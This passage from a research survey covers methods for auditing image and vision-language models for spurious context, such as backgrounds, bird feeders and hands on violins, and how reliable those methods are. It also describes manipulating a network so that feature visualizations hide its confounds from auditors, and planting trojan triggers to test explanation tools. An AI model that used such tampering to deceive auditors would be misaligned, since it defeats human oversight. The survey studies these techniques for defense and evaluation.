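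Mohammad and Younis's results also show that edited pictures can reveal which of two models depends more on context without revealing how often users will see a mistake. On unedited COCO photographs, models that relied more on context tended to report absent objects more often (a rank correlation of 0.78 over 18 models, or 0.89 without the 20 flawed pictures). Mohammad and Younis also predicted the size of each model's error by multiplying its reliance by the share of questions where the context misleads, then adding its ordinary error. For COCO questions where the context mostly misleads, the predicted error averaged 37.0%, but the real error was 7.8%. The predictions were much closer on two other photograph collections, at 32.1% against a real error of 28.7% and 31.3% against 26.4%.

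If only the altered pictures in a comparison are synthetic, a model might react to their synthetic appearance rather than their content. A simple control is to use the same image model to produce both the ordinary and the altered pictures. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini to redraw the ordinary pictures as well as make the altered ones.

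### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Cutting out objects by hand is slow. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) automated most of the work. One person marked which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contained the bird in 287 Waterbirds images, which took a little over four hours. A small network trained on these labels then located the bird in the remaining training images. The program cut out each bird, filled the hole with an inpainting model, and pasted the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

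Roder and Schweighofer used the swapped images for training rather than auditing. They removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set. Worst-group accuracy was then 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% with training on the swapped images, which is good evidence that the background had caused most of the errors under ordinary training.

An auditor could use the same program to make test pictures. In some of the experiments, masks that included some of the original scene around the bird did little harm, but masks that were too tight sharply lowered worst-group accuracy, perhaps because they left parts of the bird in the "background". In an audit, those leftover parts would spoil the context-only pictures. The program also can't separate an object from things in front of it or attached to it, so it would be of little use for pictures of hands on a violin.

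In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) used background swaps to examine three trained models, two versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, which classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They made four composites of each Waterbirds test bird, 23,176 in all, keeping the bird's size and position fixed. They compared swaps to the other type of background, such as from land to water, with swaps to a different scene of the same type. The same-type swaps control for effects of a new background other than the change of type.

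When the models chose among the names of 200 species, changing the type of background moved the gap between the waterbird and landbird scores more than the control did, by a factor of 1.67 for OpenAI's CLIP, 1.56 for the other CLIP and 1.39 for SigLIP. As expected, accuracy rose in every comparison when birds were moved to their usual type of background and fell when they were moved away from it.

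Swapping in another scene of the same type, as a control, had 72% of the effect of changing the type (a ratio of 1.39). An auditor who made only land-to-water swaps would have wrongly attributed the whole effect to the change from land to water. In this test, SigLIP fell short of the 1.5 ratio that Sahoo and colleagues had set as their criterion. They also warn that traces left by the pasting limit any causal conclusion.

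SigLIP was also one of the three models for which Dhimoila and colleagues' probes showed no sign of the Waterbirds confound. The two results are compatible because Sahoo and colleagues had SigLIP match pictures to text instead of training a probe on it.

### SpuriVerse

For general-purpose vision-language models, nobody can label the training data by context in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's mistakes and worked back to possible confounds:

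1. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from four existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then looked at its own errors and attributed 1,717 of them to spurious features, which it named.
3. People reviewed these cases and accepted 194, correcting the named feature where necessary.
4. For each accepted case, an image generator made 10 pictures with the feature and 10 without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
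5. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max answered the question for every picture. Yang and colleagues kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one model by 30 percentage points or more, which left 124.

In one example, a model shown a person holding an umbrella on a sunny day answers that the weather is rainy. The generated pictures all show sunshine, and half include an umbrella. If the concept is rain, they fill the context-only and "neither" cells of the two-by-two design. They can show that an umbrella leads the model to answer "rainy", but not whether the model would miss rain when there is no umbrella.

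GPT-4o's explanations were unreliable, and human reviewers rejected 89% of the cases it put forward. The instruction in step 2 described the error as "most likely due to spurious correlation", which encouraged the model to agree.

The final test is also quite coarse. If a model's true accuracy is 50% both with and without the feature, the standard error of the measured difference is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 10) = 0.22

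or 22 points. A drop of 30 points means only three more wrong answers out of ten, and a single model would show one by chance 13% of the time. Because one of three models is enough, the chance of a false pass rises to 35% if their errors are independent. The models saw the same pictures, so their errors are probably correlated and the true figure lies somewhere between. Chance matters less for easy questions: at a true accuracy of 90%, the two figures are 3% and 9%.

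However, chance cannot explain all the passes in the benchmark. If no feature had any effect, only about 67 of the 194 cases would pass, even at a chance pass rate of 35%, but 124 did. If every real case passed, about 37 of the 124 passes would be false at an accuracy of 50%, and about 7 at 90%.

The human review keeps these numbers tolerable. If Yang and colleagues had sent all 1,717 candidates to the final test, between 200 and 530 of the 1,523 that people rejected could have passed by luck at an accuracy of 50%, outnumbering the real cases. But the review is not independent proof, because a person can judge that an umbrella might suggest rain but not whether it did so in this model. The reviewers were also two members of the team, and their software let them see how models answered one generated picture of each kind. Retesting the 124 cases on new pictures, 50 with the feature and 50 without,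 would cut the standard error to 10 points. It would cost about $1,000 at the 8 cents per picture that Yang and colleagues paid.

They tested 15 models on the finished benchmark. The table gives the accuracy of six of them, in percent, as of 2025.

| Model | 124 original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0 | 41.6 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 50.5 | 83.7 |
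| o3 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 85.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7 | 41.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 47.2 | 82.2 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, which suggests that many models choose the same wrong answers. But the gap between these images and ordinary questions exaggerates the effect of the features. Yang and colleagues chose the images because GPT-4o had failed on them, so its low score was guaranteed, and questions that one strong model gets wrong tend to be hard for others. A fairer comparison would be with the generated pictures that lack the feature.

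When Yang and colleagues warned GPT-4o in the prompt about spurious features, its accuracy on the original images rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. GPT-4o could evidently detect the relevant features for many of these questions but gave them too little weight.

No SpuriVerse scores for later models seem to have been published, so the benchmark provides little evidence about the best models of late 2026. Related tests give some reason to doubt that newer or larger models avoid the problem automatically. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) covers 194 models. In comparisons where only size changed, larger models gained 2.6% in ImageNet accuracy on average but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a set of city and country cars with matching backgrounds and nearby objects. According to *Causal-HalBench* (2025), context changes affected some newer models, such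 as Qwen2.5-VL, more than older ones.

One newer score is harder to interpret. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 73.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B on MM-SpuBench, a benchmark that asks a model to choose which feature best identifies an object. Yang and colleagues object that a model can choose a spurious feature in its answer while using the right one to recognize the object.

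### Minimal pairs in text

With text, a program can check whether an edit removed the suspected feature. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used edits checked this way to find out which patterns in the training data two text classifiers had learned. Its main dataset was MultiNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. In this dataset, pairs that contain "never" have 2.86 times the odds of being contradictions, but that correlation doesn't show that a model uses the word.

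Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read 5,000 examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. They kept the patterns that were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, then checked whether the classifier chose that label too often when the pattern was present but the label was wrong.

For the patterns that remained, GPT-4o rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning. It might turn "The committee never approved the plan" into "The committee rejected the plan every time". The line of code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model judged whether the meaning had survived. If not, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if its removal significantly lowered the probability of the associated label:

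average change = mean of [P(label | edited text) − P(label | original text)]

Counterfactual texts confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not rely on the patterns associated with contradiction. The two classifiers had the same training data, so a list of correlations in that data would have been wrong about at least one classifier. On film reviews, where the task was to tell praise from criticism, the method confirmed no patterns, which is some evidence that it doesn't raise false alarms on every task. BERT and RoBERTa are small models from 2018 and 2019, so the results may not carry over to current language models.

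The pairs are also not always minimal, because when a text contained several suspected patterns, GPT-4o by default removed them together. The method credited each pattern with the resulting change if that pattern's own line of code confirmed its removal. A pattern with no effect could therefore be credited with the effect of another pattern removed at the same time. For a second task, detecting toxic comments, Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter version that removed one pattern and kept the others.

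Rewriting a text can introduce changes that nobody is checking for. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how much a property such as positive sentiment raises the score from a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. When they used GPT-4o to rewrite text, it nearly always corrected typing errors, whatever they had asked it to change.

Their solution was to rewrite every text twice. Suppose a reward model ignores sentiment but deducts 0.3 points for typing errors, and it scores an error-filled negative review at 1.0. If GPT-4o rewrites the review as positive and also removes the errors, the new version scores 1.3, and comparing it with the original wrongly suggests that positive sentiment adds 0.3 points. If GPT-4o then rewrites the positive version as a negative one, the text still has no errors and again scores 1.3. Comparing the two rewrites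 correctly shows that sentiment has no effect on the score.

This works if the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and add the same amount to the score whatever the sentiment. For example, it fails if GPT-4o makes texts longer only when it turns them positive. Redrawing the ordinary pictures with the same image model follows the same reasoning and has the same weakness.

### Contexts that nobody suspects

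The main limit of all these methods is that someone must first suspect the context. An auditor who makes pairs for hands and music stands can measure both effects well but won't learn whether stage lighting matters. The pairs may also hide an unlisted confound. If removing the player also removes the black concert dress, the auditor will attribute any effect of the dress to the hands. Swapping the whole background tests many contexts at once, but the auditor can't tell from a large effect which of them the model uses.

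Ravuru and Srivastava used a language model to suggest possible confounds, which widens the list but restricts it to patterns that fit in a line of code. A comment's irony or assumed audience would be hard to express that way. Yang and colleagues drew their possible confounds from GPT-4o's mistakes, so their benchmark could not have included a confound that led GPT-4o to the right answer every time, as hands do in most pictures of violins.

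## Can pictures of learned features reveal absorbed context?

Feature visualization can suggest contexts that nobody suspected. The auditor generates an image that strongly activates some part of the network, then looks for anything in it that isn't part of the object, such as the arms that appeared in Google's generated images of dumbbells. Because the method doesn't start from the model's mistakes, it can also reveal contexts that usually lead to the right answer.

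### How the pictures are made

Let s(x) be the number the auditor wants to raise for an image x, such as the activation of one neuron or the score of one class. A program starts from random noise or plain grey and computes the gradient of s, which gives the effect on s of a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises s:

new x = x + step size × ∇s(x)

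The program repeats this step many times without changing the network. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 steps for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*.

Without constraints, the result is mostly noise and fine repeating patterns, which excite the network strongly but don't occur in photographs. One remedy is to penalize differences between neighboring pixels, but this also blurs real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the network after these changes keep growing. A third is to allow only images that a generative model trained on photographs could produce.

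The third remedy gives the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts of a picture came from the network and which from the generative model. This matters when searching for absorbed context, because a generative model trained mostly on pictures of violins in players' hands may add hands even if the network doesn't use them.

Optimized pictures also look strange for a statistical reason. If R(x) is the penalty and λ its weight, the program finds the x with the highest s(x) − λR(x). *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is the single most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), and that such an image can be very unlike a typical one. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads,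 even though that sequence would practically never occur.

Zhou and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce many realistic images that activate the feature. They tested this on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a recent image model. Human raters gave the resulting sets of pictures an average of 2.92 out of 4 for clarity, compared with 1.92 for an older optimization method. But clear pictures can still misrepresent the feature, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favoring natural images could hide unnatural patterns that the model uses.

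A simpler companion method is to look at the training images that activate the feature most, which are real and usually varied. However, if they all show hands on violins, the auditor can't tell whether the feature responds to the hands or the violins. Optimization can separate the two, because an optimized picture tends to include hands only if they raise s. But one optimized picture may show only one of several things that activate the feature. For example, one neuron that Olah and colleagues examined responded to cats, foxes and cars. Using both methods is therefore safer than relying on either alone.

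### Noodles and woks

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) applied feature visualization to a whole layer at once. They ran a million ImageNet training images through the 2014 network InceptionV1 and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each image. A program arranged these activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each cell, it averaged the activations and generated a picture of the average. It also estimated how much each cell raised the score of each class.

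When Carter and colleagues compared the cells for "frying pan" and "wok", something like noodles appeared on the wok side. They suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans, though they did not report a count. To test the effect on the network, they pasted some noodles into a photograph of a frying pan. This lowered the "frying pan" score, but by less than similar patches had lowered the original class's score in their other examples. They had half expected this, because the noodles were near the middle of the comparison and so favored "wok" only slightly. The network had probably absorbed noodles into its concept of a wok, but their influence seems modest.

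Pasting an object into a photograph can show that a pattern affects the network's answer without showing that the pattern is context. In another example, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark". This happened because the network used similar features for red stitching and for a shark's teeth and mouth, not because sharks appear with baseballs in the training data.

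Carter and colleagues also tested ten sample patches on 1,000 training images and compared them with patches of random noise, to check whether the patches worked just by covering up the object. Their patches changed the label to the intended class about two times in five. Because some of them were patches like the baseball, this figure doesn't measure how often absorbed context changes a label.

The method requires someone to choose which classes to compare, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs. Carter and colleagues themselves suggest that a different approach would be better for a systematic search.

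### An audit of every ImageNet class

Neuhaus and colleagues ran such a search one class at a time. Their network has 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. For a photograph x and a given class, each neuron contributes its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. We write ψ(x) for the list of these 2,048 contributions. The class score is their sum plus a constant.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they looked for combinations of neurons instead. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of data varies most. Applied to the contributions for all the training photographs of one class, it gives directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If m is the average of ψ over those photographs, component l's share of the class score is

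α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × [(ψ(x) − m) · v_l]

and the shares add up to the whole score, apart from a constant:

class score = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

Suppose there are only two neurons, and a photograph's contributions are 4 and 2 above the class average. If v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), its entries sum to 1.4 and the photograph lies 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 units along v₁, so the first component's share is 1.4 × 4 = 5.6. For v₂ = (0.8, −0.6), the same calculation gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The shares total 6, which is how far the photograph's score is above the average.

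This approach suits contexts that appear in only some of a class's photographs, because these make the contributions vary. One of the leading components for "hummingbird" corresponded to the bird feeder. A context that was equally prominent in every photograph would be included in the constant, leaving the auditor no component to inspect. Real contexts vary in size and visibility, so this would rarely happen completely, but a nearly universal context might be harder to find than a common one.

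Neuhaus and colleagues then made a picture for each component by starting from a grey image and raising α_l for 200 steps, with a limit on the total change. Because they started from grey, any feeder in the picture had to come from the component and not from a photograph.

They needed an adversarially robust network for this, meaning one trained on images that had been slightly altered to cause mistakes. Raising a score in a robust network tends to produce recognizable objects, whereas in an ordinary network it produces meaningless noise. But robust networks are less accurate. Theirs scored 57.4% on ImageNet, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network of the same design (ResNet50). They therefore audited a stand-in, and any confounds they found still had to be checked in the networks people would really use.

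For each class, they made pictures for the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A machine learning researcher saw each of these pictures along with the five training photographs that had the highest α_l. Heatmaps marked the areas of each image that contributed most to the component. The researcher marked a component as spurious if it met three criteria:

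1. The picture mainly showed an object that did not belong to the class.
2. The five training photographs consistently showed the same object.
3. The heatmaps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object.

The first reviewer spent about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and labeled 337 components as spurious. A second reviewer checked these and rejected 15, which left 322 in 233 classes. The second check could remove false alarms but not recover anything the first reviewer had missed. The 13 hours exclude the computing time for 128,000 pictures.

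### Photographs of the context alone

To test whether these features affected real classifications, Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs that showed the context without the object. They chose 100 features, each from a different class, and searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for those with the highest α_l. They kept 75 photographs per feature. For each photograph, two people had to agree that the context was present and the object absent, and at least two of four networks (the robust one and three ordinary ones) had to misclassify it as the feature's class. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, includes the class "dumbbell".

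They compute an AUC for each class. For "hummingbird", it compares the network's "hummingbird" probabilities for ImageNet test photographs of the bird with those for photographs of a feeder alone. A network that ignored the feeder should score 1. The table gives the average over the 100 classes for some of the networks they tested. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more classes.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
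|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 82.8% | 0.748 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 81.2% | 0.851 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |

More accurate networks generally did better, though the two ordinary ResNets were an exception. Training on ImageNet-21k first also helped, perhaps because that dataset has separate classes for some of the contexts, such as flags and bird feeders. Some individual results were much worse than the averages. The robust network's AUC for "flagpole" was only 0.279, so a flag without a pole usually got a higher "flagpole" probability than a test photograph from the class itself.

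A network with a high AUC can still have a serious fault, because AUC depends only on which photographs score higher. If every violin scored 0.99 and every pair of empty hands 0.90, the AUC would be a perfect 1, yet the network would label every pair of hands "violin". Similarly, for "quill", where the context was handwriting, a ConvNeXt-L with an AUC of 0.93 labeled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill". An auditor should therefore report the share of wrong labels as well as the AUC.

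The AUC also doesn't measure how often a typical photograph of a feeder would cause a mistake, because the selection favored photographs that had already misled at least two networks. To avoid this bias, Neuhaus and colleagues also collected ten photographs each of bird feeders, buildings like those that appear with gondolas, and US flags, without using any network to choose them. The robust network labeled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". With 1,000 labels available, a photograph with neither the object nor the context would hardly ever get one of these labels by chance. For at least these three contexts, then, the effect is not a product of the selection.

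The same 30 photographs provide evidence that the components themselves were partly responsible. Neuhaus and colleagues changed the network's class scores by subtracting any positive share that came from a spurious component:

corrected score = class score − sum of max(α_l(x), 0) over the spurious components

The number of wrong labels fell from 21 to 7, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by only 0.6 percentage points. The correction raised the robust network's mean AUC from 0.630 to 0.763. It helped other networks much less. For example, it raised the ImageNet-only ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.819. The components may therefore match the context less closely in networks other than the one that produced them.

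*SpurLens* (2025) also used the 100 classes to test newer models that handle both images and text. It had GPT-4 propose 32 possible contexts for each class and measured their effects on the models. For the tench, a freshwater fish, reeds had the largest effect in both Llama 3.2 (22 percentage points) and GPT-4o-mini (5.3 points). Picking the largest of 32 measured effects somewhat exaggerates its size, because some will be large by chance.

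### The earlier audit of single neurons

An earlier project, *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), examined single neurons instead of combinations. Singla and Feizi also used a robust network, and for each of 232 classes they selected the five neurons with the largest average contribution to the class score. Crowd workers saw the five photographs that activated each neuron most, along with heatmaps and versions of the photographs altered to activate it more strongly. They judged whether the neuron responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. A neuron counted as spurious for a class if at least three of five workers chose a separate object or the background. One such neuron responded to fingers in photographs of Band Aids.

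Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the audit to all 1,000 classes, which required 25,000 judgments. They reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes, nearly twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues later found. The two audits differed in several ways:

| | Single neurons | Combinations of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Shown per class | 5 | 10 |
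| Basis for choosing them | Average contribution to the class score | Confidence of the network in the picture |
| Picture starts from | A training photograph | Plain grey |
| People judging | Five crowd workers, by majority | One researcher, with a second checking |
| What counts as spurious | Anything outside the object | Context likely to trigger the class alone |
| Result | 630 in 357 classes | 322 in 233 classes |

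The total of 630 also includes duplicates. For "groom", four of the five neurons responded to nearly identical photographs, yet workers labeled three of these neurons as spurious and the other as part of the object. In a follow-up study, Singla and colleagues asked workers whether the heatmaps still highlighted the same thing in photographs that activated the neuron less strongly. Most workers said yes for 96.5% of the neurons labeled as part of the object, but for only 86.8% of those labeled as spurious.

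Despite its larger total, the neuron audit missed the hummingbird's feeder because the top five neurons for that class responded to very similar photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed that the network used in the neuron audit also relied on the feeder, so the audit had missed a real confound. It reported nothing spurious for 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet.

Each audit may have missed features that the other found. Those 46 classes are among the 233, so the two audits can have at most 187 classes in common, and the neuron audit must have flagged at least 170 classes in which Neuhaus and colleagues found nothing. Some of the features it flagged there are probably too weak to trigger the class alone, but others may be harmful ones that the stricter method overlooked. Neither list can therefore serve as a complete reference for measuring recall.

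More recent work has tried to replace the human judges. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words that make an image generator produce pictures that the classifier assigns to a chosen class. A language model then describes what the pictures have in common. The search takes about ten minutes per class, so all of ImageNet would take about a week on one machine.

They tested the word search on 15 classes with features that the neuron audit had labeled spurious. On average, 63% of the pictures activated the intended class, compared with 43% when the prompt was only the class name. But results varied widely between classes, and the 20-point difference has a standard error of about 13 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. This is only modest evidence that the search finds context that the class name would miss.

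### How far can the pictures be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise a serious objection to feature visualization. They altered a network so that it handled the optimized images differently from photographs, which let them choose what the pictures showed, in one case the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use such a method to hide a confound from an outside auditor.

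Networks that nobody has tampered with have a related problem. Geirhos and colleagues made a picture for each class in InceptionV1 and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs of the same class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were no more alike than those caused by photographs of different classes. They became more similar in later layers, but by then the network had already processed the pictures and photographs differently. A picture can therefore activate the "violin" output without showing how the network recognizes violins in photographs.

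The third part of the objection is mathematical. Two networks could both give their highest violin score to the same picture of a violin in a player's hands, yet one might score a violin alone at 0.95 and the other at 0.10. Only the second depends on the hands, but you couldn't tell that from the picture. Geirhos and colleagues prove more generally that, without strong assumptions about a network, the images with the highest and lowest scores can't guarantee a correct prediction of whether another image will score nearer the top or the bottom. They recommend using the pictures to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

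Neuhaus and colleagues had already largely followed this advice. For the 100 features in Spurious ImageNet, the evidence that a network misreads the context is its responses to real photographs, so the conclusion would hold even if the pictures that prompted the search were misleading. Support for the other 222 features is much weaker because most have not been tested this way. Their precision is unknown, although the training photographs and heatmaps provide some evidence beyond the pictures.

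The objection is more serious for recall. If a picture fails to show a context that the network uses, the auditor will have no reason to collect photographs of that context, and the test can't reveal the omission. Geirhos and colleagues' comparison covered an ordinary network, so pictures from a robust network may be more faithful, but that would need a separate check.

Using a separate robust network also reduces the risk of deception, because a company that tampered with its own model could not affect pictures the auditor made with another network. The auditor could then try the photographs on the company's model. However, the separate network may not share all of the company model's confounds, especially if the auditor doesn't have the same training data.

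Some contexts are also hard to see in any picture. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss signals with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender. Staining differences between pathology laboratories could be similarly hard to see, because they affect the whole slide and a person looking for a misplaced object might not notice them.

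## Do people find a confound they were not told about?

In both ImageNet audits, the reviewers knew they were looking for spurious features, and nobody had a complete list of what the network had learned. A trial with a planted confound avoids both problems. Researchers train a known confound into a model, give people an explanation tool without mentioning the confound, and count how many notice it. Because the researchers chose the confound, they can check whether each answer is correct.

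### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who has to approve a model for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They built faulty models for three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and telling ten dog breeds apart. To make a model faulty, they changed the training images of one class by adding a hospital tag, adding two vertical stripes or blurring the background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty class.

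To check that a model really used the planted signal, Adebayo and colleagues took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the marked class, added the signal, and measured how many moved to that class:

spurious score = P(prediction with signal = marked class | prediction without signal ≠ marked class)

If adding the tag moves 180 of 200 such images, the score is 0.90. They counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. These thresholds make the right answer clear but exclude models that depend only moderately on a context.

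They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was the saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affect a class score. The simplest version uses the same gradient as feature visualization, but displays its size at each pixel instead of changing the image:

map(x) = |∇s(x)|

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients sums it along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals while working back through the network. The second kind of explanation, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept vector that the auditor trained on example images. The third kind ranks training images by their influence on the model's error for a given image.

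For the saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues used an index of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They made three comparisons:

1. **Known signal:** the faulty model's map of a tagged image against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
2. **Cause for concern:** the faulty model's map of an untagged image against a sound model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because nothing would alert an auditor who had no tagged images.
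3. **False alarm:** the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high value is bad, because a sound model would look faulty.

The table gives results for the hand X-rays. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients scored about the same as the plain gradient.

| Measure | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
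| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but not the blur, even in images that contained the blur. Guided backpropagation did best on the known tag and worst on the other two measures, perhaps because its maps depend little on a network's later layers. Every method produced false alarms. The sound models ignored the tag, but their maps of tagged images still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map of the tag.

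The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown tag. But a similarity of 0.37 is weak on their own scale, so the faulty and sound models' maps differed considerably even without a tag in the image. The maps of two sound models trained from different random weights might differ just as much, and the measure includes no baseline for this.

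TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the auditor tested for them by name, but performed poorly on the blur. When the auditor tested only parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist, the scores for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues also cut the images into segments automatically and used these as concepts. This isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

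The influence rankings had a similar limit. For a tagged image, the faulty model's most influential training images included more tagged ones, but an auditor would have to choose a tagged image and notice the pattern. The share of top-ranked images from the correct class, a common quality measure, even improved for the faulty models.

### What 200 participants decided

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. One group knew about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings.

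| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, faulty model | Informed, sound model | Informed, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No tool led uninformed participants to reject the faulty model conclusively. Among informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected it.

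However, the explanations did have some effect, though not enough to make uninformed participants reject the faulty model. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated it one point below the sound model, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. The influential images lowered the ratings of both models equally, which suggests they made people more cautious in general. The ratings measure willingness to recommend a model, so they don't show how many people identified the fault, and some could have distrusted the faulty model for an unrelated reason.

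An explanation can also make people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions. Uninformative explanations had this effect in a human study described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), where the tasks included telling huskies from wolves. Some later work tests only people who have already been told about confounds. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), the instructions explained that a model can mistake snow for a sign of a wolf before asking participants to mark spurious concepts.

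### Is the information there at all?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disputed part of this result. They first showed that the three similarity measures can be misleading. In a toy task, they compared perfect heatmaps with pure-noise heatmaps. On the known-signal measure, the perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the cause-for-concern measure, both scored 0.99 or higher.

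Their alternative replaces the human auditor with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish explanations of 70 faulty models from those of 70 sound ones, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. The classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and guessing would score 50%.

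All the methods beat guessing. Heatmaps identified the faulty models with 98.7% to 100% accuracy on one collection of shapes and 72% to 83% on a simpler collection. On the first collection, accuracy was at least 98% even for images from other classes that did not contain the planted signal. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious clue in those heatmaps that a person could have used.

This is good evidence that explanations can contain traces of a fault that people miss, but it does not solve the engineer's problem. The classifier was trained on 140 labelled models, and the faulty ones had the same kind of fault as those in the test. It had far more information than the informed participants in the earlier study. An engineer with one model and no examples of the fault could not train such a classifier. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on models with a planted square and test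 it on models with a planted stripe. Even then, it would only detect that a model was faulty, without identifying the context.

### Twelve planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a larger trial with trojans, planted faults in which a trigger in the image causes a particular wrong label. They put 12 triggers into one ImageNet network by altering a small share of its training images. The triggers were of three kinds:

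| Kind | Example | How often the examples of this kind worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Elephant-skin texture makes any image an "ice cream" | 82.0–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 30.8–42.8% |

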